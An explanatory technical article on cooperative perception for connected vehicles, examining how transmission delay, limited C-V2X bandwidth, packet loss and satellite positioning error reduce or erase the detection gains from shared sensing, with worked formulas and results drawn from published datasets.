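# Communication delay and positioning error in cooperative driving perception: how shared sensing degrades and how to test whether it still helps

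## How connected vehicles combine what they sense

In cooperative perception, a vehicle detects surrounding objects by combining data from its own sensors with data from other vehicles or roadside units. An automated vehicle normally relies on its own cameras, radar and LiDAR, a laser scanner that produces a cloud of three-dimensional points marking the surfaces its beam hits. These sensors cannot see through a building or a parked lorry, and they capture only a handful of points or pixels from a distant object. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio links help with both problems by providing data from sensors in other locations.

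Early systems shared lists of detected objects, which led to message standards from the standards bodies ETSI and SAE, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Computer-vision researchers have since tried sharing raw sensor data and the internal features of neural networks. They use the terms collaborative, collective and cooperative perception more or less interchangeably.

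Wan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a junction where a building hides pedestrians from an approaching vehicle. In a simple version, the ego vehicle (the one that receives shared data and whose perception is being assessed) drives east towards the junction. A pedestrian behind the building on its right is about to step out. Across the road, a roadside unit (a LiDAR and a radio on a pole) has a clear view of the pedestrian. The roadside unit is the collaborator, the term for any other vehicle or roadside unit that sends data to the ego vehicle. Roadside units make good collaborators because their height reduces obstruction and they are always there, whereas other connected vehicles come and go.

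### From the roadside unit to the ego vehicle

The roadside LiDAR completes a sweep every 100 milliseconds, the usual length of one frame in this literature. Some of the points it records fall on the pedestrian. A neural network encodes all the points as a feature map, a grid of numbers laid out as if seen from above. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used fusion method, covers an area of 280 by 80 metres with 176 by 48 cells and stores 256 numbers in each. A cell is about 1.6 metres across, so the numbers in one or two cells represent the pedestrian.

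The roadside unit sends this map with two small labels: the time at which it sensed the scene, and its pose, meaning its position and heading on a common map. A two-dimensional pose is enough for most purposes, and it has three numbers, (x, y, θ), with θ measured anticlockwise from east. Write the ego vehicle's pose as ξᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, θᵢ) and the collaborator's as ξⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ, θⱼ). The ego vehicle first works out where the collaborator stands relative to itself:

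Δx = (xⱼ − xᵢ) cos θᵢ + (yⱼ − yᵢ) sin θᵢ

Δy = −(xⱼ − xᵢ) sin θᵢ + (yⱼ − yᵢ) cos θᵢ

Δθ = θⱼ − θᵢ

This triple is the relative pose. A point that the collaborator measured u metres ahead of itself and v metres to its left then has these coordinates, ahead and to the left, for the ego vehicle:

x′ = Δx + u cos Δθ − v sin Δθ

y′ = Δy + u sin Δθ + v cos Δθ

Suppose the ego vehicle is at (10, 0) facing east, so θᵢ = 0°, and the roadside unit is at (40, 12) facing south, so θⱼ = −90°. The relative pose is (30, 12, −90°). The roadside unit measures the pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to its right, so u = 20 and v = −10. The formulas give x′ = 20 and y′ = −8, so the pedestrian is 20 metres in front of the ego vehicle and 8 metres to its right, behind the building.

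With both feature maps in the same coordinates, the ego vehicle fuses them, and a last network stage, the decoder, turns the fused map into boxes around objects. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Collaborative 3D Object Detection in Presence of Pose Errors*, write the whole chain in four lines, where O is what a sensor observed, F a feature map, M a message after transformation and B the final boxes:

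Fᵢ = encode(Oᵢ)

Mⱼ→ᵢ = transform(ξᵢ, (Fⱼ, ξⱼ))

F′ᵢ = fuse(Fᵢ, all Mⱼ→ᵢ)

Bᵢ = decode(F′ᵢ)

A vehicle on its own performs only the first and last lines, with F′ᵢ = Fᵢ.

Faults enter this chain at two places, and one of them is the timestamp. The roadside unit sensed the pedestrian at time tⱼ and the ego vehicle uses the data at a later time tᵢ; the difference is the message age. In 100 milliseconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 1.4 metres. The ego vehicle has moved too, but it records its own poses and can use the old and new ones to shift the received map, as Xu and colleagues do in V2X-ViT. This shift cannot correct for the motion of other road users, because the ego vehicle's poses do not include their speeds.

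The relative pose is the other place where errors enter. Any error in ξᵢ or ξⱼ, commonly from satellite positioning, carries into Δx, Δy and Δθ and displaces everything the collaborator sent. The displacement caused by a heading error grows with distance. The pedestrian is about 22 metres from the roadside unit, so a heading error of one degree shifts the pedestrian's reported position by 39 centimetres.

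### The recordings that researchers use

Five public datasets recur throughout the literature, three simulated and two real.

- Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *OPV2V*, simulated 11,464 frames of traffic in which two to seven connected vehicles share data, using the driving simulator CARLA.
- V2XSet, which came out with V2X-ViT, is also a CARLA simulation; its 11,447 frames add roadside units, and its standard test adds delay and pose error.
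- Li, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *V2X-Sim*, joined CARLA to a traffic-flow simulator and produced 10,000 frames at junctions, with two to five vehicles and a roadside unit in each scene.
- Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *DAIR-V2X*, recorded real traffic at 28 junctions in Beijing from one vehicle and one roadside unit, the arrangement closest to the scene with the hidden pedestrian.
- Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *V2V4Real*, drove two sensor-equipped cars within 150 metres of each other around Columbus, Ohio, and released 20,000 real LiDAR frames.

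Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023) observe in their survey, *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving*, that simulation dominates because real recordings with several equipped vehicles are so expensive. A simulator also supplies exact poses and clocks, so a researcher can add a known error and measure its effect. Real recordings already contain some error. In V2V4Real, for example, the two cars took their relative pose from GPS, and their sensors could be up to 50 milliseconds out of step. The datasets are a few years old but still in use. *ViCo3D* (2026), a LiDAR detection method, reports results on DAIR-V2X and V2XSet.

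Detecting the pedestrian would not count in many of the published results, because the main benchmarks on OPV2V, V2XSet and V2V4Real score only vehicle detection.

### Raw points, feature maps or finished boxes

The four-line chain describes one of three ways to cooperate, which differ in how far the collaborator processes its data before sending.

In early fusion, the roadside unit sends its raw LiDAR points to the ego vehicle, which converts them to its own coordinates, adds them to its own point cloud and runs one detector on the result. This keeps all the sensor data and gives the detector more points per object. In V2X-Sim, the average labelled object has 184 LiDAR points from a single observer and 876 when several observers contribute. However, sending raw points takes a lot of bandwidth. In DAIR-V2X, the roadside points come to about 1.38 megabytes per frame, so ten frames a second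 would need about 110 megabits per second, four times the 27 that the V2X-ViT and OPV2V papers assume for the radio link.

In late fusion, the roadside unit runs its own detector and sends only the finished boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence. For DAIR-V2X, that averages 336 bytes per frame, roughly a four-thousandth of the size of the raw points. The ego vehicle must then decide which received boxes duplicate its own, usually with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes any other that overlaps it heavily. Yu and colleagues instead pair boxes by distance, using an algorithm that finds the best overall assignment. Late fusion works across different makes of sensor and detector, and Liu and colleagues described it in 2023 as the predominant choice in industry. Its weakness is that errors by the roadside detector carry through to the final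 result. If that detector filters out the pedestrian as noise, no box arrives, and the few points the ego vehicle might have from another angle cannot recover the detection. If both observers see the same car but the received box is two metres out of place, the overlap may be too small for suppression to remove the duplicate, and the ego vehicle then registers two cars instead of one.

Intermediate fusion sends the feature map. In V2V4Real, a compressed map takes 0.20 megabytes, compared with 0.96 for raw points and 0.003 for boxes. The ego vehicle combines the maps cell by cell. A simple rule keeps the larger of two values in each cell, but most newer methods use attention, in which the network learns how much weight to give each collaborator at each location. For the cell behind the building, a well-trained network should give almost all the weight to the roadside unit, and the attention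 maps that Xu and colleagues plotted for V2X-ViT show more weight on roadside data in hidden areas. A misplaced map causes a different problem from a misplaced box because the pedestrian's features fall in a neighbouring cell and mix with whatever the ego vehicle sensed there.

Intermediate methods also differ in when they apply the transformation. In V2X-ViT and OPV2V, each collaborator first learns the ego vehicle's pose, then moves its raw points into the ego vehicle's coordinates and encodes them. This is more accurate than encoding first and moving the resulting feature map, and it raised V2X-ViT's detection score on V2XSet from 0.623 to 0.712. But the collaborator has to encode the scene again for every receiver. Lu and colleagues judged that impractical when many vehicles are nearby, so they had each collaborator broadcast one feature map to all. Results from the two designs are therefore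 not strictly comparable, even on the same dataset.

### Scoring a detection

The score just quoted is based on two measures. The first, intersection over union (IoU), is the overlap between the predicted box and the true box divided by their combined area (or volume). Seen from above, the pedestrian might fill a square of 0.6 by 0.6 metres. If the predicted square is 0.2 metres off to one side, the overlap is 0.24 square metres and the combined area is 0.48, so IoU is 0.5. For a car measuring 4 by 2 metres, a 0.2-metre error along its length gives an IoU of 0.90. The same error lowers IoU far more for small objects, which is why Yu and colleagues, in their single-sensor tests, accepted pedestrian detections at an IoU of 0.25 but required 0.5 for vehicles.

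Average precision (AP) summarizes a list of detections in one number. Suppose the junction holds three cars and the pedestrian, all counted as one class for simplicity. The ego vehicle alone reports car A with confidence 0.9, car B with 0.8, a false box with 0.6 and car C with 0.5. Precision and recall are calculated after each box, in order of decreasing confidence. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Precision is 1 at cars A and B and 3/4 at car C, and recall rises by a quarter with each car. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69, where the zero is for the pedestrian, whom the ego vehicle missed.

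That 0.69 is the single-vehicle baseline, the result the ego vehicle obtains from its own sensors alone. Now let the roadside unit's box for the pedestrian arrive with confidence 0.7. If it lands in the right place, AP rises to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. If it lands too far away to reach the required IoU, it counts as a false box, the pedestrian still counts as missed, and car C slips further down the list. AP is then (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.65, and the ego vehicle would have scored better with its radio off. (A planner might well prefer a warning half a metre out of place to no warning at all. AP makes no such allowance.)

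Published scores pool results from thousands of frames and specify the IoU threshold. AP@0.7 accepts a box only if its IoU is at least 0.7. The list of true objects includes those that only a collaborator could sense. In OPV2V and V2XSet, for instance, it includes any vehicle hit by at least one laser point from any connected observer. The baseline is low partly because of these objects, and should be, since cooperative perception is meant to detect hidden objects.

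### Where cooperation stops helping

Xu and colleagues compared all three kinds of fusion with the baseline on the real recordings in V2V4Real, first without transmission delay and then with the collaborator's data one frame old. AP here is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the ego vehicle receives | Megabytes per frame | AP@0.7, no delay | AP@0.7, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single-vehicle baseline) | 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
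| Boxes (late fusion) | 0.003 | 26.7 | 22.4 |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion, five methods) | 0.20 | 31.8–36.9 | 26.7–29.7 |
| Raw points (early fusion) | 0.96 | 32.1 | 25.8 |

Without delay, every form of cooperation helps. Four of the five intermediate methods beat early fusion, even though early fusion has all the raw data. Early fusion is therefore evidently not the upper bound that Li and colleagues treated it as in V2X-Sim. A single frame of delay removes nearly all the benefit of late fusion.

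The V2XSet simulation adds pose error to the same delay, with standard deviations of 0.2 metres in position and 0.2 degrees in heading. A vehicle using only its own sensors scores 0.402 in AP@0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Late fusion drops from 0.620 to 0.307 and early fusion from 0.710 to 0.384, so both end up below that baseline. V2X-ViT, which was designed to handle such faults, drops only from 0.712 to 0.614. Wan and colleagues write that all three kinds of fusion consistently outperform single-vehicle perception, but these figures suggest that this holds for clean data and may not hold otherwise. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared results with and without cooperation scene by scene and found cases where cooperation lost or misplaced an object that the ego vehicle had detected correctly by itself.

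The break-even point is the fault level at which cooperative perception is no better than the single-vehicle baseline. It has no universal value, if only because the baseline varies. On OPV2V, with the same type of encoder, Xu and colleagues report a single-vehicle AP@0.7 of 0.602, while Lu and colleagues report 0.703. The better a vehicle perceives alone, the less error it can tolerate in shared data before cooperation makes its perception worse. For the ego vehicle at the junction, the break-even point is how old the roadside unit's message can be, and how far out of place, before the vehicle would do better to rely on its own sensors.

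## How limited bandwidth turns into delay and lost data

The delay tests on V2V4Real and V2XSet delayed a collaborator's data by 100 milliseconds, but real radio links can be much slower. *COOPERSCENE* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested sending the data of six cooperative perception methods over commercial radios that use C-V2X, the cellular version of V2X. With three collaborators, one frame of data took 893 milliseconds to arrive with the fastest method and 107 seconds with the slowest. Most of that difference comes from message size.

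### What makes up a message's age

When the ego vehicle at the junction uses the roadside unit's feature map, the age of that map is a sum of six parts:

message age = sensing + encoding + queueing + transmission + decoding + waiting

Sensing takes a full LiDAR sweep, so if the timestamp marks the end of the sweep, the points on the pedestrian may already be almost a frame old. After encoding, the message waits while the radio sends older data or another radio uses the channel. Transmission lasts from the first bit to the last, and the receiver then decodes the message. The decoded data wait for the ego vehicle's next fusion cycle. With ten cycles a second, a message that just misses one cycle waits nearly 100 milliseconds for the next, and the average wait is 50 milliseconds.

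Computing alone can take up a whole frame interval. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that detecting objects on board and transmitting a standard object message takes 198.9 milliseconds, even with 8-bit arithmetic in the network, which allows about five messages a second. The fusion network also needs time after the data arrive. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues timed four methods on three graphics cards and mostly measured less than 100 milliseconds per frame. They also showed that an attacker can raise this above three seconds by altering feature maps.

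Computing delay and transmission delay have different effects. *Fresh2comm* (Wu, Peng and Yu, 2025) simulates computing delay by using older data from every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, so all the data are late but still match one another. It simulates transmission delay by using older data only from the collaborators, which makes a moving car appear in two places.

### Size divided by throughput

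If a message has S bytes and the link carries R bits per second, transmission takes

T = 8S / R

CoSDH, which sends only selected regions of the feature map, had the smallest messages of the methods Wu, Mo and colleagues tested, at 59.5 kilobytes (KB) from each collaborator and 178.5 KB from all three. The total took 893 milliseconds to send, so R = 8 × 178,500 / 0.893, or about 1.6 megabits per second (Mbps). In *Fresh, Not Full*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) set the link's capacity at the same figure. The link can then carry 20 KB per 100-millisecond frame, shared among all the collaborators.

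Even the 20 KB limit assumes that sending can use the full 100 milliseconds. *Latency-Aware Digital Twin-Assisted Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a maximum total delay, subtracts the time for extracting features, fusing them and returning the result, and leaves the remainder for sending. If computing takes 40 of the 100 milliseconds, the remaining 60 are enough to send 12 KB.

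Many experimenters choose size and delay separately, which is unrealistic because T depends on S. In the V2V4Real comparison in the previous section, boxes, feature maps and raw points all had the same 100-millisecond delay, although the raw points are 320 times as large as the boxes. At 1.6 Mbps, the boxes would arrive in 15 milliseconds, the feature maps in one second and the raw points in 4.8 seconds. Late fusion, which shares boxes and came last in that comparison, would be the only method whose data arrived within the frame.

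The calculated delay also depends heavily on the throughput that researchers assume. In *COOPERNAUT*, Cui, Qiu and colleagues (2022) mounted radios on moving vehicles and measured 7.2 Mbps for C-V2X and 2.0 Mbps for DSRC, an older technology related to Wi-Fi. *Sparse2comm* (2026) calculates transmission times at what it calls a conservative 10 Mbps and an optimistic 50 Mbps. The formula gives the following times for CoSDH's 178.5 KB and for the 1.014 megabytes (MB) that V2X-ViT needs with three collaborators.

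| Throughput (Mbps) | Where the figure comes from | KB per frame | Time for 178.5 KB | Time for 1.014 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | CoSDH's data in CooperScene | 20 | 0.89 s | 5.1 s |
| 2.0 | DSRC, measured by Cui and colleagues | 25 | 0.71 s | 4.1 s |
| 7.2 | C-V2X, measured by Cui and colleagues | 90 | 0.20 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 | "Conservative" rate in Sparse2comm | 125 | 0.14 s | 0.81 s |
| 27 | Assumed for V2X-ViT and OPV2V | 338 | 0.05 s | 0.30 s |
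| 50 | "Optimistic" rate in Sparse2comm | 625 | 0.03 s | 0.16 s |

The two C-V2X measurements differ by more than a factor of four, probably because the teams measured different things. Cui and colleagues looked for the highest rate of continuous transmission, while the CooperScene figure comes from a channel that four participants were competing to use.

Sending more data can lower accuracy because larger messages take longer to arrive. Yang and colleagues replayed CooperScene recordings and added a small stream of current data to CoSDH's late messages. By their calculation, such a stream arrives within its own frame only if it is smaller than 11.2% of the full message, which is the same 20 KB limit. A stream of 11.3% arrived one frame late and scored 5.4 AP points lower than a stream of 6.1%. The drop is sharp partly because their model rounds every delay down to a whole number of frames.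 In reality, data that arrive after 893 milliseconds wait for the fusion cycle at 900, so they are nine frames old when the ego vehicle uses them, not eight as in the model.

On Yang and colleagues' validation recordings, a delay of eight frames lowered AP@0.7 by 7.1 points, and the first frame alone accounted for 3.8 of them. Halving a long delay may therefore recover little accuracy compared with delivering a message within its own frame.

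The formula does not describe the delay well for very small messages. According to *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), Wi-Fi-family radios sending less than about 2 KB spend more time on channel access and fixed overheads than on sending the data. The paper's model assigns a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds to each trip across the link, so a protocol in which the ego vehicle first requests data and then receives it has that delay twice.

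### Accuracy over the measured link

For the CooperScene dataset, Wu, Mo and colleagues drove three vehicles around a junction where they had mounted a roadside unit on a traffic-light pole. They also recorded on motorway ramps and in car parks. The 24 scenes contain 59,000 LiDAR frames. Each participant had a Cohda MK6 radio, which follows Release 14 of the cellular standards and used a 20 MHz channel. The researchers measured throughput between every pair by having each participant send a 5 Mbps test stream to the other three and log what it received every 100 milliseconds.

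To time the transmission of perception data, the researchers split the data into 2,100-byte packets and passed one to the radio every millisecond. If the channel had accepted each packet immediately, CoSDH's 178.5 KB would have taken about 85 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the 893 milliseconds reported.

They retrained all six methods on the new recordings and used each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with two other vehicles and the roadside unit as collaborators. The labels cover only cars, so mAP equals the average precision for cars. "Unlimited" means all data arrive at once.

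| Method | MB per frame | Delay over C-V2X (s) | Implied Mbps | mAP@0.5, unlimited | mAP@0.5, C-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSDH | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 | 9.98 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 | 5.19 | 1.6 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| V2VAM | 1.27 | 11.30 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| CoBEVT | 1.50 | 12.38 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2VNet | 30.0 | 107.43 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

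Of the six methods, CoSDH scores lowest on an unlimited link and highest on the real one. Anyone choosing from published scores computed without a radio model would have ranked it last. V2VNet's score drops on the real link to about what a vehicle in this dataset scores on its own.

Wu and colleagues report a loss of up to 49%. That figure matches the drop in V2VNet's mAP@0.3 from 0.81 to 0.32, which is 49 percentage points but 60% of the original score. V2VNet's mAP@0.7 falls from 0.50 to 0.13, a loss of 74%.

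V2VNet also shows most clearly how additional collaborators can reduce accuracy. On an unlimited link, its mAP@0.5 is 0.42 with the roadside unit alone, 0.60 with one vehicle added and 0.75 with two. Over C-V2X, it instead falls from 0.33 to 0.27 and then 0.23 as the vehicles are added, while the delay grows from 64 to 77 and then 107 seconds. Each additional sender puts another 10 MB on the shared channel, so all the data arrive later. Wu and colleagues add that the ego vehicle goes through hundreds of frames between deliveries without any benefit from cooperation.

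The other methods follow this pattern only partly. V2X-ViT improves from 0.43 with one other vehicle to 0.53 with two, even though its delay rises from 1.3 to 7.0 seconds. Parked and queueing cars may explain this, since their positions are still correct seven seconds later. Adding the roadside unit to the two vehicles changes each of the six methods' scores by at most 0.01 in either direction, but even on an unlimited link it adds only 0.01 or 0.02.

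The delays are best read as orders of magnitude for one type of radio at one site. For CoSDH and ERMVP, they correspond to 1.6 Mbps regardless of the number of collaborators, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from an average rate. For V2X-ViT, the implied rate varies from 2.1 Mbps with one vehicle to 0.6 Mbps with a vehicle and the roadside unit.

### Contention, lost packets and jitter

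Radios within range of each other share a channel's limited capacity. DSRC radios listen before sending and wait if another radio is using the channel. C-V2X radios that communicate directly reserve regularly recurring time slots that seem free. Two vehicles that cannot detect each other's signals may pick the same slot, and their packets then collide at a receiver between them. The collisions repeat at every interval until one vehicle chooses a new slot. A C-V2X radio also cannot receive while it is sending. The review *Environmental and Safety Impacts of Vehicle-to-Everything Enabled Applications* (2022) describes a study in which C-V2X delivered a high share of packets overall but lost packets in bursts. The study attributed the bursts to the recurring reservations and the inability to receive while sending.

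Packet loss affects large messages such as feature maps more, because they fill many packets and losing any one leaves the message incomplete. In CoSDH, one collaborator sends 59.5 KB, which fills 29 packets of 2,100 bytes. If each packet independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the upper end of what Cui and colleagues measured, the whole message has a 23% chance of arriving intact (0.95²⁹). A 20 KB message of ten packets has a 60% chance. When losses come in bursts, more messages arrive complete for the same average loss, but the damaged ones have larger gaps. Tests often assume independent losses, as *LR-V2X* (2026) does in its main experiments, though it also tests bursts.

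Wu and colleagues tested what problems remain when messages are small. Each vehicle sent only a thinned-out set of the laser points inside the true boxes around objects. The researchers call this an oracle-style test because a real vehicle would not know the true boxes in advance. The small messages kept the average delay over C-V2X to 31.46 milliseconds, well within one frame, but 38.19% of the packets were still lost. Throughput was 0.72 Mbps, compared with 1.25 Mbps on the unlimited link. Taking 38% from 1.25 leaves 0.77, so lost packets explain nearly all of the gap. Detection accuracy also remained below that of the unlimited link.

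Delay also varies from packet to packet, which is called jitter. One cause is the recurring slots, since a packet that just misses its slot has to wait for the next one. In *SEE-V2X*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded jitter whether or not packets were generated in step with the slots. At a busy junction, they also had four participants each send 4,000 bytes of perception data every 20 milliseconds. Each participant therefore sent 20 KB per frame, as much as the CooperScene figure allows for all collaborators combined. Jitter makes compensation harder because the ego vehicle cannot subtract a constant delay and instead needs an accurate timestamp on every message.

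### Age of information

Message age describes a single message when it is used. The age of information can be measured at the receiver at any time, and is the current time minus the time at which the receiver's newest data were sensed. It grows by one second every second and falls when fresher data arrive. This definition suits driving better than that of Wu, Peng and Yu, who count the time since the last packet was received, because theirs would give an age of zero when a one-second-old message arrives.

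On a saturated link, the average age of information is considerably higher than the delay. Suppose the collaborators take 893 milliseconds to send a frame of data, then immediately start sending their newest one. Each frame is 893 milliseconds old when it arrives, and the ego vehicle has nothing newer until the next frame arrives, by which time the first is 1,786 milliseconds old. The average age is about 1.3 seconds.

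That assumes the senders discard the frames in between. If they queue every frame instead, the sensors add 178.5 KB every 100 milliseconds while the link removes 20 KB. After ten seconds, a new message would wait more than a minute. The replay by Yang and colleagues avoids this backlog by supplying a full CoSDH message for every frame, each eight frames late, which would require 14.3 Mbps on a real link. Their main method therefore sends a full message only every tenth frame.

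Wu, Peng and Yu model how the age depends on traffic. In place of a fixed throughput, they use Shannon's formula for the highest rate that a noisy channel can carry:

R = B log₂(1 + SNR)

B is the bandwidth in hertz. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the power received from the sender divided by the sum of the noise power and the power received from all other vehicles sending at the same time. In the simulation, received power falls with the cube of distance, so the signal from a collaborator twice as far away is an eighth as strong.

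The bandwidth is 10 MHz and the message is 1.06 MB. If two senders are equally strong at the ego vehicle, each has an SNR of about 1, the data rate R is 10 Mbps, and the message takes 0.85 seconds. With four such senders, the SNR falls to about 1/3 and the message takes 2.0 seconds.

Using vehicle positions from DAIR-V2X, the researchers simulated three, four and five vehicles on one channel. With power divided equally among the links, the mean delays were 15.2, 7.3 and 44.3 (in seconds, judging from their discussion). For five vehicles, the variance was 30,000, which means a few links were extremely slow. Shifting power from the strongest link to the weakest reduced the mean delays to between 0.11 and 0.26. The pattern is plausible, but these reduced delays are too short for current radios to achieve. They imply data rates of up to 79 Mbps, about 50 times the CooperScene rate, on half the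 bandwidth. The simulated vehicles could transmit at up to 23 watts, while the CooperScene radios used 0.1 watts.

### What the standards require

The European standard for cooperative perception, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), avoids most of the size problem because it is built around lists of objects rather than feature maps. Each message gives the sender's position and field of view, then lists the objects the sender is tracking, with their motion, uncertainty and time of measurement. At 1.6 Mbps, sending the bounding boxes for an average DAIR-V2X frame would take less than two milliseconds.

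The standard saves bandwidth partly by letting information grow older. According to *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a vehicle sends at most one message every 0.1 seconds, always includes newly detected objects and leaves out those that have changed little. In the paper's simulation, a roadside unit collected tracks over 0.1 seconds when vehicles sent everything, but had to collect them over one second under the ETSI rules. The ego vehicle at the junction would learn of the pedestrian promptly but could then receive updates less often.

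Congestion control can slow messages further. Under the ETSI scheme that *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes, a station calculates the load on the channel every 200 milliseconds and gives each service a limit, either in bits per second or as a minimum interval between messages. The limits are tightest where many connected vehicles are close together, such as at crowded junctions, where vehicles also block the view of pedestrians most often. Small messages still seem to work with many vehicles. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) simulated more than a hundred thousand vehicles on recorded routes and found that cooperative awareness, in which vehicles broadcast their own position and speed, remained feasible in realistic traffic.

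The mobile-phone standards body 3GPP sets targets for the network rather than rules for the sender. iTecSpec reproduces its requirements for cooperative collision avoidance, which are 2,000-byte messages sent 100 times a second, with at most 10 milliseconds of delay and 99.99% reliability. The payload alone comes to 1.6 Mbps, so one vehicle would fill the link that carried CoSDH's data in CooperScene. 3GPP measures delay from the sending application to the receiving one and counts a packet that arrives after the limit as lost. With a 100-millisecond limit, a link that delivers every CoSDH message after 893 milliseconds would therefore have zero reliability.

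### Whether newer radios help

The same formula applies to a faster radio, with a larger R. To deliver a frame of data from three collaborators within 100 milliseconds, the link would need 14 Mbps for CoSDH, 81 Mbps for V2X-ViT and 2,400 Mbps for V2VNet. A modest improvement on Release 14 radios could provide 14 Mbps, but 2,400 Mbps is unrealistic on a channel that every vehicle at a junction has to share.

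*Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) reports the largest field measurement on 5G, in which 14 roadside sensor nodes sent 839,951 messages to a cloud server over about 100 minutes. Around 99% met a 100-millisecond limit that included local processing time. Message size hardly affected delay within the range tested, because scheduling and the route through the network took longer than sending the data.

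Those messages contained finished detections, so the result supports late fusion over 5G but does not show how well 5G would carry feature maps. The measured time also ends at the cloud, so it excludes delivery to a vehicle. Each node sent about ten messages a second, so a 1% failure rate means that one message from each node was late roughly every ten seconds.

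## How satellite positioning errors enter the shared picture

Even when a message arrives on time, the ego vehicle can place its contents in the wrong position on the map, because it calculates that position from estimates of its own pose and the collaborator's. *SeA-RVINS* (Hu and Wu, 2026) reports that on a 20-kilometre drive through Austin, Texas, standard software for high-precision satellite positioning was wrong about the car's position by more than a metre over half the time, and by 59 metres at worst.

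### Where a pose comes from

The satellites of a GNSS such as GPS broadcast timed radio signals. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the receiver's clock is off by far more than a nanosecond. The receiver therefore solves for its clock error along with its three coordinates, which requires signals from at least four satellites. Atmospheric delays and small errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks still cause position errors. Under an open sky, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is typically 5 to 10 metres in three dimensions, according to *Real-time loosely coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization* (2026).

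Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) removes most of this error by using a second receiver at a known location, the base station. Both receivers have nearly the same atmospheric and satellite errors, so subtracting one receiver's measurements from the other's cancels them. RTK also uses the phase of the carrier wave, which a receiver can measure to within millimetres. The software must work out how many whole wavelengths lie between the receiver and each satellite, because the phase measurement does not include these numbers, which are called integer ambiguities. Once they are correct, the position is accurate to centimetres. *ForVis* (2026) quotes a specification of 6 millimetres horizontally for one current receiver, plus a millimetre for every kilometre to the base station.

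Commercial correction services bring some of this accuracy to ordinary vehicles. The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) reports that one of them, Trimble's RTX, kept horizontal error below 0.5 metres 95% of the time. It also reports that confirming how often such services fail without warning would take an impractical amount of test driving.

A single antenna gives a position but no heading. A car can estimate its heading from its direction of travel, but not while it waits at a junction. Two antennas can provide a heading even when the car is stationary, but if they are a metre apart, a sideways error of one centimetre between them turns the heading by 0.6 degrees. Most systems also carry an inertial measurement unit (IMU), whose gyroscopes and accelerometers track turning and acceleration between satellite fixes. A car can also match its LiDAR scan to a stored 3D map, which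 gives both position and heading and needs no satellites except perhaps for a first guess.

### How each source fails

The survey *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) identifies reflected signals as the dominant source of error among tall buildings. If a building blocks the direct signal and only a reflection arrives, the receiver overestimates its distance to the satellite. If both arrive, the reflection distorts the measurement. A distant base station cannot correct these errors because it does not receive the same reflections. At the junction, the building that hides the pedestrian also blocks part of the sky, so the ego vehicle's position estimate may be worst where it most needs the roadside unit's data.

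Blockage also interrupts carrier-phase tracking, so the receiver loses count of the whole wavelengths and RTK has to work out the counts again. *Robust Position Estimation by Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filter without Integer Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) points out that the software can also settle on the wrong counts, which is worse in one respect because the result still looks like a precise fix. Even Hu and Wu's system, which combines RTK with cameras and an IMU, accepted a set of counts for only 46% of the Austin route.

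RTK also stops working if the corrections, which often travel over a mobile network, do not arrive. During the drone flights under trees in *ForVis*, RTK dropped out repeatedly, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the canopy, reflections, the mobile link or the correction service.

In a tunnel, the vehicle has to rely on its IMU and wheel sensors, whose errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Wheel sensors limit this growth. *CONSORT* (2026) models the drift of robots without GPS with a variance proportional to distance travelled, so the standard deviation doubles when the distance quadruples. The drift is larger along the direction of travel than across it.

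Position estimates from LiDAR also drift without a stored map. In *UrbanV2X*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two routes in Hong Kong with Fast-LIO2, which tracks motion by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones with help from an IMU. Its RMSE was 29 metres on the shorter route and 43 metres on the longer one. The software did not correct for drift when the vehicle returned to a place it had already passed. Long gaps between satellite fixes are common in Hong Kong even without tunnels. On two loops through another dense district of the city, satellite positions were available only about 40% of the time.

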